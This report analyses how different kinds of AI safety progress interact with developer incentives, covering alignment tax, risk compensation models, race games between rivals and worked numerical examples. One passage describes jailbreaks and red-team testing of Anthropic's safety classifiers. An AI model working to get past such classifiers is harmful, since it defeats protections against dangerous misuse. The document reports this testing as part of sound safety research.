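# Three kinds of AI safety progress: cheaper, more effective and performance-enhancing

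## Three ways a safety technique can improve

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much of this research produces techniques, such as ways of training a model, filters that screen its output, and methods of testing and monitoring. The companies that build AI systems choose which techniques to use and how much to spend on them while competing for customers and technical leadership. The effect of a better technique therefore depends partly on what developers do once they have it. In this report, a system's safety level is the probability that deploying it causes no disaster, and its performance is how capable, useful or competitive it is, apart from its safety.

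One way a safety technique can improve is through cost reduction, which means reaching an already attainable safety level with less money, computing power, time or lost performance. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, guards some of them with classifiers, smaller programs that read a conversation and block it if it turns to something like chemical weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a stronger filter that needed more computing power, then redesigned it to use about a fortieth as much as that filter, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

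An effectiveness gain raises the highest level of safety attainable at a given level of performance. Moving some safety training into pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, is probably an example. Developers do most safety training after this phase, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed synthetic text into the pretraining data and found that the benefit added to that of later training. This is an effectiveness gain only if more spending on later training could not have reached the same level of safety by itself, which the result does not show.

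The third kind of progress, performance-enhancing safety, makes a product safer and also makes it perform or sell better. For example, software that detects pedestrians more reliably makes a self-driving car both safer and easier to sell, because consumers are unlikely to buy an autonomous vehicle that does not combine safety with performance (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*). For language models, the usual example is preference training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant people want to use.

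One technique can improve in more than one of these ways. The redesigned classifiers were cheaper, and they also held up better than any other system Cunningham and colleagues tested. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. The drop in mistaken refusals counts as a cost reduction rather than performance-enhancing safety, because a model with the filter is still slightly less useful to an honest customer than a model without one.

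### The curve of safety against spending

The three improvements can be shown on a graph with spending on safety on the horizontal axis and the safety level on the vertical axis. The curve climbs steeply while there are cheap precautions left to take, then flattens towards the safety ceiling, the level that no amount of spending can exceed with present methods. A cost reduction moves the curve to the left, so that each attainable level takes less spending. An effectiveness gain raises the ceiling. Performance-enhancing safety, in its pure form, leaves the curve unchanged but increases what the developer gains by moving up it, because each unit of safety now has private value beyond the disaster it averts.

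A worked example makes the difference concrete. It is an illustration made for this purpose, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature. Let safety be

s = m(1 − e^(−x/c))

where x is spending, m is the ceiling and c is a cost parameter: the larger c is, the more any given safety level costs. The developer stands to lose V in a disaster and earns b from the market for each unit of safety, so it picks the x that maximises (V + b)s − x. It keeps spending until one more unit of money brings in exactly one unit of benefit, which happens when (V + b)(m/c)e^(−x/c) = 1. Solving for safety and for spending gives

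s* = m − c/(V + b)

x* = c ln(m(V + b)/c)

provided that m(V + b) is larger than c. If it is smaller, even the first precaution costs more than it is worth to the developer, which spends nothing.

In the baseline case, m = 0.9, c = 1, V = 10 and b = 0. The developer spends 2.20 and reaches a safety level of 0.80, which leaves a one in five chance of disaster. The table compares this baseline with one improvement of each kind. Its second column gives the safety level if the developer kept spending 2.20.

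| Change | Safety if spending stays at 2.20 | Safety the developer chooses | Spending the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Cost reduction: c falls to 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Effectiveness gain: m rises to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| Performance-enhancing safety: b rises to 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.89 |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, chosen so that each gives 0.85, so they don't show which kind of progress is easiest to achieve. After the cost reduction, the developer could reach 0.89 on its old budget, but it cuts spending by about a third and settles for 0.85. After the effectiveness gain, it barely changes its spending, and the better method delivers nearly all of the benefit. When the market starts to reward safety, the whole gain comes from the developer's decision to spend more. A developer can therefore cut its safety budget and still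 make a safer product, so anyone who judges developers by their budgets needs to know which kind of progress caused a change.

In the formula for s*, safety equals a ceiling, m, minus a shortfall, c/(V + b). Cost reductions and market rewards shrink the shortfall but don't raise the ceiling. As c falls to zero, safety approaches the ceiling of 0.9 but never passes it, so a developer would still face a one in ten chance of disaster even if safety measures were free.

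Which kind of improvement helps more depends on how much the developer has at stake. When V drops from 10 to 1.5, the developer chooses a safety level of only 0.23. Halving the cost then raises that level to 0.57, while the higher ceiling raises it only to 0.28. When V is 100, safety starts at 0.89 and the higher ceiling helps more, adding five percentage points compared with half a point from halving the cost.

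V counts only the developer's own losses, which is a serious omission for disasters. Harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker is an externality, and Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in *The IAEA Solution* that new technologies often combine private benefits with widely spread risks. Suppose the disaster in the example would cost everyone together 100, of which the developer bears 10. A developer that weighed the full loss would spend 4.50 and reach 0.89, but the actual developer spends 2.20 and reaches 0.80. Performance-enhancing safety can close part of that gap without any law, since b has the same effect in the formula as V. But b depends on what customers notice and pay for. They might pay extra for a car that protects its passengers but little extra for one that protects pedestrians.

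### Wants, technology and rivals

Developers choose both how safe and how capable to make a system. In economists' terms, safety and performance are substitutes if cheaper safety leads a developer to choose less performance, and complements if it leads to more. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) explains the terms with vegetables. If carrots get cheaper, a shopper who thinks carrots and potatoes are much the same will buy more carrots and fewer potatoes, so for that shopper they are substitutes. A shopper who likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in a stew will spend some of the saving on more potatoes, which makes them complements. A shopper between these two cases will buy exactly as many potatoes as before.

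The complements case is often the worse one for safety. A developer that responds to cheaper safety by building something more powerful may lose some of the safety gained, all of it, or more than all of it. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as everyday examples, in which the extra risk usually reduces the benefit without cancelling it. It argues that competition makes the problem worse in AI because companies take on risk to beat each other.

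In Trammell's account, a safety advance often works as a cut in the price of capability. It lets a developer build more capable systems for the same risk, and people tend to buy more of a good when its price falls. Trammell also distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work of its own because others have already done some. The fall in spending from 2.20 to 1.45 in the table is closer to crowding out, because the developer puts less effort into safety but does not build anything more dangerous.

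The technical tradeoff is how much harder or easier safety becomes to produce as performance rises, regardless of what the developer wants. Jensen and colleagues represent it with a single number, θ (theta). In their model, the safety that a given amount of computing power produces is proportional to p^(−θ), where p is performance and safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves those odds. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect them. If θ is negative, a higher-performing system is easier to make safe, which they suggest may be true where only safe systems perform well by the market's standards.

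The sign of the tradeoff can differ within the same product. Investment that improves a car's driving may well make it safer, while letting the existing software drive on city streets as well as highways makes a given level of safety more expensive. Jensen and colleagues expect a positive tradeoff for decisions like the second, about how widely to use a system.

Writers mix up the two senses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that people often view investments in safety and in capability as substitutes, because safety work takes computing power and time and so slows development. This reasoning is about resources and doesn't settle what a developer would do if safety work took half the time. The developer might well put the freed time into capability, in which case safety and performance would be complements in the sense above, even though they compete for the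 same computers.

How rivals respond to each other is a separate question, which neither their preferences nor technology settles. Analysts model competition by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the familiar bad case in which each firm has a reason to cut safety to win, and each cut encourages competitors to do the same.

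Rivalry can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at its own steady pace. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leader is ahead of the threshold. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not, and when the danger is high, the reverse is true. In the middle range both are equilibria, so firms with identical technology and aims may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress widens the range in which restraint can last, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

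Rivalry is also distinct from the externality, though the two usually occur together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses "hazard externality" to mean that an AI lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and compares the effect of this externality with that of the contest to arrive first. In a scenario with three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for about 65% of the catastrophe risk that racing adds relative to a common rule on speed. If that chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%. These figures depend on assumed inputs and on averaging over the order in which Gan removes the two forces, so their exact values deserve little weight, but they show that making each lab answer for the harm it causes would leave part of the race in place. When one lab alone slows down in this model, the others slow only part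 of the way.

An experiment supports keeping these explanations separate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether unsafe choices come from people's appetite for risk, the level of risk they face or the changing state of the race. It varied the maximum risk across three versions of a game and reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices. A laboratory game is very different from a company's board making decisions, but the result suggests that a technique's effect may depend on who is ahead when it becomes available.

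### Paying the alignment tax and reducing it

People who work on AI safety usually call these burdens the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra burden of an aligned AI system (one that does what its makers intend) over an equally capable unaligned one. It can be money, computing power, developers' time or lost performance, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has divided it into three taxes. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the largest possible tax, the aligned system would be useless, so the choice would be between an unaligned system and none.

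Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The encyclopaedia entry *Alignment tax* describes his two strategies. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to bear it or by helping groups of them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes much the same distinction between "safety tech", which provides more safety for each bit of usefulness given up, and "safety budget", which is how much usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

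Competition makes a large safety tax hard to pay, because a lab that pays it can lose business to one that does not. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, argues that the tax need not fall on everything a system does. Developers could keep expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one and handled 1% of the work, the total bill would rise by 9%. The safe agent would be no cheaper per task, but the developer would spend less than if it used that agent for everything. The argument requires that someone can identify the dangerous tasks in advance.

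A lower tax also makes developers more likely to adopt a technique, as *Alignment Pretraining* argues. The paper counts both the difficulty of fitting the technique into existing training and any loss of general ability as part of the tax. Redwood Research warns against relying too heavily on this argument. A developer that adopts safety measures to satisfy its staff, a regulator or the public will choose whatever satisfies them, which may not be the measure that improves safety most relative to its tax.

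"Reducing the tax" describes cost reductions well and the other two kinds badly. The phrase takes for granted that a sufficiently safe system is already on offer at some price. In the worked example no budget buys a safety level of 0.93 while the ceiling is 0.9; once the ceiling is 0.95, that level costs 3.86. One could call this a tax cut from infinity, but the phrase hides the fact that the thing was not for sale before. (The higher ceiling also brings the price of the old 0.80 down from 2.20 to 1.85, which is one reason the kinds are hard to tell apart in practice.)

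The term "alignment tax" also fits performance-enhancing safety techniques poorly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a technique that raises the score has a negative tax. Developers would want such a technique even if they didn't care about safety.

Another weakness of a single figure for the tax is that the tax may change as systems grow more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) points out that some people talk of solving alignment, after which the spending can stop, while others talk of paying a tax forever. He shows that both are special cases of a tax that varies with capability. The worked example leaves out this variation because it holds performance fixed and lets the developer choose only how much to spend on making a given system safe. The next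 step lets the developer choose performance as well.

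## How a single developer responds to each kind of progress

The simplest model of a developer that chooses its own performance comes from *Notes on risk compensation*. It has one AI lab and no rivals. People outside the lab do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys the system. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or does no harm. The probability that it does no harm, which is the safety level, is

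e^(−C/S)

Survival is certain at C = 0. Each additional unit of capability lowers the chance of survival by a fixed proportion, and that proportion shrinks as S grows. Some useful AI carries no catastrophic risk, so Trammell lets C = 0 stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe.

The lab's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and zero if it does not. Trammell measures capability, C, by its worth to the lab, so each additional unit adds one to the payoff. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without the risky system than a catastrophe, and it would be positive for most people.

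The lab in this model does no safety work of its own, so outside work can't crowd it out, and the lab can respond only by changing C. The order of moves also matters, because if the lab fixed C before outsiders added safety work, more work would always mean more safety. Trammell thinks people often picture their own careers this way, but developers also react to what safety researchers have already done.

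### Why more safety work can lower safety

The lab maximises e^(−C/S)(C + k). A little more capability raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two rates are equal, so C + k = S. This gives

C = S − k

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

provided that S is larger than k. If it is not, any risky deployment costs the lab more than it offers, and the lab stays at C = 0.

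Suppose k = 1 and S = 2. The lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. If outsiders double their safety work to S = 4 and the lab keeps C at 1, survival rises to 0.78. But the lab's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers survival to 0.47. When S doubles, the lab's best choice doubles C + k, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples, so the ratio of C to S, which determines the risk, rises.

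If k is 0, C doubles when S does, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than catastrophe. If k is positive, which most people would consider the normal case, safety work lowers survival.

The lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so it would welcome the extra safety work. Whether anyone else should welcome it depends on how they value the status quo. Trammell's calculation can be extended to an observer who values capability just as the lab does but has a different k. The doubling leaves that observer worse off if their k is above about 6.

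One commenter on the post doubted that labs and safety researchers want such different things, since many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from AI. The commenter thought the two groups disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Trammell replied that preferences probably differ too, for instance between people who care mostly about the next few decades and people who care about the distant future, but he accepted that disagreement about the facts might matter more.

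Optimism makes compensation worse when a lab overrates each improvement in safety. Suppose the lab thinks survival is e^(−C/S²) when it is really e^(−C/S). With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 then raises C from 3 to 15 and cuts survival from 0.22 to 0.02. If the lab instead always believes that S is twice its true value, it takes more risk at every level of S, but extra safety work still moves survival in the same direction as it would if the lab were accurate.

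### Cheaper capability

Trammell explains the result by treating the lab as a shopper for two goods, capability and survival. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at any given chance of survival, so it is exactly the cut in the price of capability mentioned earlier. A cut in the price of survival would give the most extra survival to a lab that bought little capability, but here a lab at C = 0 already has a survival chance of 1 and gains nothing. In Trammell's analogy, carrots are capability and potatoes are survival, so this sort of safety work is like better carrot farming, which a government would not fund if it wanted people to eat more potatoes.

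More safety work counts as cheaper safety in this model because it reduces the performance the lab must give up for a given chance of survival. To keep survival at 0.61, the lab must limit C to 1 when S is 2, but can raise it to 2 when S is 4. The lab responds to cheaper safety by choosing more performance, so safety and performance are complements in the sense defined earlier. Trammell describes the same change as a reduction in the survival given up for each unit of capability. The lab then chooses less survival, so he treats capability and survival as partial substitutes.

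The result is not specific to the exponential curve. If survival is 1 − C²/S, so that the first steps in capability carry almost no risk, a lab with k = 0 again keeps survival constant, at two thirds. If survival is S/(C + S), however, the danger grows so slowly that, once S exceeds k, the lab's expected payoff keeps rising with C and no choice of C is best. Trammell's statement that his results also hold for this curve is therefore not quite right.

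Trammell's practical advice follows from the shopping argument. Someone who only wants to raise the chance of survival should favour work that helps less capable systems most. Ideally, that work would make the middling system a lab was going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the powerful system the lab was too worried to deploy. Trammell also notes a reason to do the opposite. If researchers already concentrate on systems close to release, work on more advanced ones is less likely to crowd out somebody else's.

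He would also favour areas where developers respond slowly, because risk is lower until they do. He would favour improvements that developers underrate as well. The extreme case would be to keep an improvement secret, but a lab can hardly use a method it has not heard of. Testing models for dangerous abilities is another option, since it can correct a lab's view of the risk without making capability cheaper.

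### An upper limit on capability

The analysis so far puts no upper limit on C. In practice, beyond some point, more capability or wider deployment would not be worth the expense even if it were perfectly safe. The table shows the results for k = 1 when C cannot exceed 1.

| Safety work, S | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C with a limit of 1 | Survival with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
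| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.88 |

With the limit, safety work first lowers the chance of survival, because it makes deployment worthwhile, and then raises it once the lab has nothing more to gain from capability. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

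Heroin is his example of an activity far below its limit. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger puts people off. If it became as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now, and eventually kill more people. He suspects that distance from the limit also explains why compensation seems stronger in NASCAR racing than in ordinary driving.

Trammell acknowledges that the sudden turn at S = 2 is unrealistic. A real developer near its limit would probably still respond a little to better safety. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most fields, because many activities are near their limits and people take time to adjust. But he sees no reason to assume it must be partial, and says he does not know how large it is for AI.

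### Higher ceilings and more valuable products

Trammell's model covers only changes in S. The extensions below, which are not his, apply his set-up to effectiveness gains and performance-enhancing safety.

An effectiveness gain raises the safety ceiling a, where the probability of survival after deployment is a·e^(−C/S). Even a barely capable system carries a risk of at least 1 − a, which the lab can avoid only by not deploying. Raising a multiplies the lab's expected payoff from deploying by a constant, which does not change the best C, so a lab that deploys still chooses C = S − k. If the lab was already deploying, survival therefore rises in proportion to a. With S = 2 and k = 1, raising the ceiling from 0.9 to 0.95 raises survival from 0.55 to 0.58.

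A higher ceiling can still backfire by persuading a cautious lab to deploy. Holding the system back gives the lab k for certain, so it deploys only if

a > (k/S)e^(1 − k/S)

With S = 2 and k = 1, the lab deploys only if the ceiling a exceeds 0.82. At a ceiling of 0.8, it withholds its system and nobody is at risk. At 0.9, it deploys, and the chance of survival drops from 1 to 0.55. An effectiveness gain is therefore safest when developers have already decided to deploy, and most dangerous when the low ceiling was stopping them from deploying.

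The effect of a better method also depends on which systems it works on. Suppose the ceiling starts at 0.85, so the lab deploys at C = 1 and survival is 0.52. A method that raises the ceiling to 0.95 for every system increases survival to 0.58. If the method works only on systems with C of 0.5 or less, the lab chooses C = 0.5 and survival rises to 0.74. If it works only at C of 2 or more, the lab chooses C = 2 and survival falls to 0.35. The same ten-point improvement can therefore raise or lower survival, which supports Trammell's advice about less capable systems.

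Suppose a performance-enhancing safety technique multiplies the value of each unit of capability by v, so that the payoff from survival is vC + k. The lab then chooses C = S − k/v. With S = 2, k = 1 and v = 2, it raises C from 1 to 1.5, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. Doubling the value of capability has the same effect on the lab's choice as halving k, because either change halves the value of the status quo relative to capability. This calculation leaves out any direct safety benefit from the technique, which would have to offset the drop in survival. If C was already at an upper limit of 1, the lab would not raise it.

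The worked example in the previous section had the opposite result, with market rewards leading the developer to choose more safety. In that example the market paid for safety itself, whereas here it pays for capability. Suppose instead that customers pay a fixed 0.5 for a system that proves safe, however capable it is. The payoff becomes C + 1.5, the developer cuts C to 0.5, and survival rises to 0.78. So a technique that makes a product both safer and more valuable may make the developer more or less cautious, depending on whether the extra revenue grows with capability.

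### How much developers hold back

A developer compensates only if it is holding back out of fear. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted in 2024 that AI developers were holding back much, and thought they might go at nearly full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. In that case C is already at its limit, so safety work helps without prompting an increase in C. Even if developers did become cautious, the commenter argued, much technical safety work would help them agree on how large the risks are, which would make the one developer who underrates the danger less likely to press ahead alone.

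Trammell broadly agreed about the present, but guessed there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks. A developer might then hold back a great deal, and so have plenty of room to respond when safety improves.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. In June it released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, and kept a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards as a separate model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The sequence fits Trammell's account, in which better safeguards make a developer willing to deploy, but we can't tell from it whether the release left the world at greater risk than withholding the model would have.

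In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Faster progress on either would presumably have let the company start sooner, a form of risk compensation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models.

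By at least one estimate, these steps are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. If these delays make up most of the restraint, C is still close to its limit and the commenter's objection largely stands.

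A developer's voluntary restraint can also weaken as safety improves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Trammell's model gives another reason for this, because a binding limit on C would stay fixed as S rose. He suggests pairing policies that raise S with a cap on C for the same reason.

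### What a one-developer model leaves out

In Trammell's model, a catastrophe is equally bad whatever system causes it. *AI Safety* (2024) drops that assumption and reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a developer's response to incentives. In its example, a climber uses chalk as a safety device. The chalk helps her climb higher before she falls, so the fall is worse. Likewise, if an AI system keeps growing more powerful until its safety fails, a measure that postpones the first failure could make that failure worse. This argument depends on a failure eventually happening, so it loses its force if the measure can prevent failure altogether, or if people can use the extra time to find one that does.

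The model also has no rival labs, so a lab can avoid the risk by not deploying its system. In reality, a competitor might deploy its own system anyway. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes how Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. The company said that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards.

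A lower k can represent this in the formula. If the prospect of a rival's system cuts k from 1 to 0.5, a lab with S = 2 raises C from 1 to 1.5, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. A lower k captures only part of the effect of competition, because a lab's gain from extra capability also depends on how capable its rival's system is.

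## Two rivals deciding how advanced a system to deploy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology, such as AI for cyberattacks or for analysing intelligence. Either state may cause a disaster that harms both, such as an accidental nuclear war. Two companies would face much the same choice if each wanted to be first and each would suffer from the other's mistakes.

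Stafford and colleagues marked their November 2022 draft as preliminary, and it seems not to have been published in a journal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) still cites it as a technical report.

### The rules of the game

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. In every round, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and it can deploy any version up to its own level. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version or the more cautious level-1 version, which it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the level-1 version, which is still risky because the state has just learned to build it. If a round doesn't decide the contest, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. States have a reason to wait because a state that reaches level 3 has mastered the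 technology and can win without risk.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. In the example that Stafford and colleagues chart, the leader's cautious version has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. The leader's most advanced version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, so if its disaster risk is 18%, it wins 77% of the time. The laggard's only version would carry the same risk but win just 32% of the time.

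The state that deploys the more capable version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the two versions are equally capable, the order is random. In the example, each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level after each round.

Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −1 if there is a disaster. If it loses the race, its payoff is negative by an amount between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. An enmity of 0.3 means that losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Since enmity is below 1, each state would rather lose than see a disaster, and it takes risks only to improve its chance of winning.

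### How a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

Suppose one state starts at level 2, the other at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If the most advanced versions carry a disaster risk below about 17%, both states deploy them. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses its cautious version, though both would use their most advanced versions if the laggard caught up. Above about 20%, the leader waits as well, and both would use only their cautious versions if they were tied.

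Solving the game with these settings gives the overall risks in the table, which also shows what happens when enmity is 0.6.

| Disaster risk of the most advanced version | What the states do at enmity 0.3 | Chance the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Both deploy their most advanced version | 6% | 6% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most advanced version | 17% | 17% |
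| 18% | Leader uses the cautious version, laggard waits | 9% | 19% |
| 22% | Both wait | 4% | 24% |
| 35% | Both wait | 4% | 8% |

At enmity 0.3, cutting the most advanced version's risk from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall risk. Even if researchers made that version almost as safe as the cautious one, the overall risk would be about 5%, still higher than when the technology was too dangerous to use.

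Part of the increase comes from the states' reactions to each other. At 18%, the laggard doesn't deploy because its chance of winning is too small to justify the danger, so the leader can be cautious. At 16%, the laggard deploys, and the leader then does better with its most advanced version, which gives it the first attempt and usually ends the race before the laggard gets a turn.

When the states are tied at level 2 and both plan to use the cautious version, each has an expected loss of about 0.22, from a 9% chance of disaster and a roughly even chance of losing the race, which counts as a loss of 0.3. A state that switches to its most advanced version goes first and nearly always settles the race, so its expected loss is little more than that version's own disaster risk. Switching therefore reduces a state's expected loss once that risk falls below about 20%. Both states then switch, and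 the chance of disaster rises from 9% to about 21%.

Proposition 1 in the paper proves a more general version of this result for tied states. If the less capable technology works moderately well and the cautious version is safe enough, there is a threshold for the most advanced version's disaster risk. Above the threshold, neither state uses that version, so its disaster risk has no effect on the overall risk. An improvement that lowers the disaster risk below the threshold makes the overall risk jump, and further improvements then steadily reduce it. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern numerically when one state is ahead.

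Higher enmity raises the level of risk at which states switch to the most advanced version. At an enmity of 0.6, tied states that plan to be cautious each expect to lose 0.36, so they switch once that version's risk is below about a third. If its risk is 22%, these states are already using it, and cutting the risk to 16% lowers the overall risk from 24% to 17%. Safety improvements start to lower the overall risk sooner between bitter rivals because they are already less cautious. Even so, reducing enmity never raises the overall risk in this game and often lowers it.

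Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, and all these figures depend on that generous assumption. In the example, if tied states each expect the other to use its most advanced version, both will do so even when that version's risk is 35%. Making that version safer always helps such states, so the paradox applies only to rivals that have restrained themselves.

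### The frustrated laggard

A close race can be safer than an uneven one. When enmity is high and the level-1 technology works fairly well, a laggard may deploy it despite the danger, because the laggard has little chance of winning otherwise. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the overall risk falls. When enmity is lower or the level-1 technology is weaker, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If losing matters little enough, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and the risk is zero.

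Stafford and colleagues also tried versions of the game with more than two players, with no perfectly safe level, and with disasters that harm only the state responsible. Their main results held in each. They advise against reading the game as a reason to help one great power catch up with another, since reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

### Making the cautious version safer

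Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less potent version, so that states choose it over a more capable and riskier one. The example supports this when both states are already deploying. With the most advanced version's risk at 16% and enmity at 0.3, the overall risk is 17%. If the cautious version's risk is cut from 5% to 1%, the leader uses it, the laggard waits, and the overall risk falls to 2%.

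The same research can increase the overall risk if the leader was waiting. When the most advanced version has a 22% risk, the overall risk starts at 4%. If the cautious version's risk falls from 5% to 4%, the leader begins to deploy it, and the overall risk rises to 6%. The cautious version's risk must fall to just over 2% before the overall risk returns to 4%. A lone lab that had been holding back its system responded similarly to a higher safety ceiling.

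Strictly, both improvements are effectiveness gains, because each raises the safety attainable at a given performance. But cutting the most advanced version's risk from 22% to 16% works like a cost reduction. A state could already exceed the resulting 84% safety level by using the cautious version, and now it gives up less performance to reach 84%. Making the cautious version safer is closer to a pure effectiveness gain, because it raises the best safety level available to a state that deploys before mastering the technology.

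Each improvement also enhances performance slightly. The chance of a harmless failure stays the same in this game, so every percentage point of disaster risk that researchers remove adds a percentage point to the chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues say that major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. One of their practical worries is that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while substantial risks remain. They therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results with rival powers until the work has gone far enough to make a large difference.

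### The performance boundary

The game offers each state only a few versions. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues built a related model in which developers choose from a continuous range of performance levels. Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn this safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model into a web app, where users can change the assumptions and compare the results.

In the model, a curve shows the best safety available at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, but competing companies then move along it, giving up safety for higher performance. This risk compensation can cancel the entire safety gain.

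A small example shows how the offset can be exact. It is an illustration made for this purpose and doesn't use the SPT model's own equations. Two identical developers choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and the first wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The chance of no disaster is e^(−(p₁ + p₂)/S), where S is the amount of safety work available to both. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − E and a disaster is worth 0, so E plays the part of enmity. In equilibrium, each developer chooses

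p = SE/(4 − 2E)

which makes the chance of no disaster

e^(−E/(2 − E))

The second formula no longer contains S. When E is 0.6, the chance of avoiding disaster is 65% whether S is 2 or 4, because doubling the safety work leads both developers to double their performance.

The offset ends at the SPT model's performance boundary, which works like the upper limit on capability in Trammell's model. If the boundary in the example is at p = 1 and E is 0.6, the developers reach it when S is about 4.7. If S then rises to 8, they can't respond by raising performance, and the chance of avoiding disaster climbs to 78%. With E at 0.3, that chance starts higher, at 84%, but it doesn't improve until S passes 11.3. This matches Stafford and colleagues' game, where safety work also starts to help sooner when enmity is high.

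A safety improvement may therefore achieve nothing unless it is large enough to bring companies to the boundary. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because they will already be at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that better safety encourages researchers to push the boundary outwards. Modeling Cooperation expects this would cause some risk compensation, though probably less than when companies operate far from the boundary.

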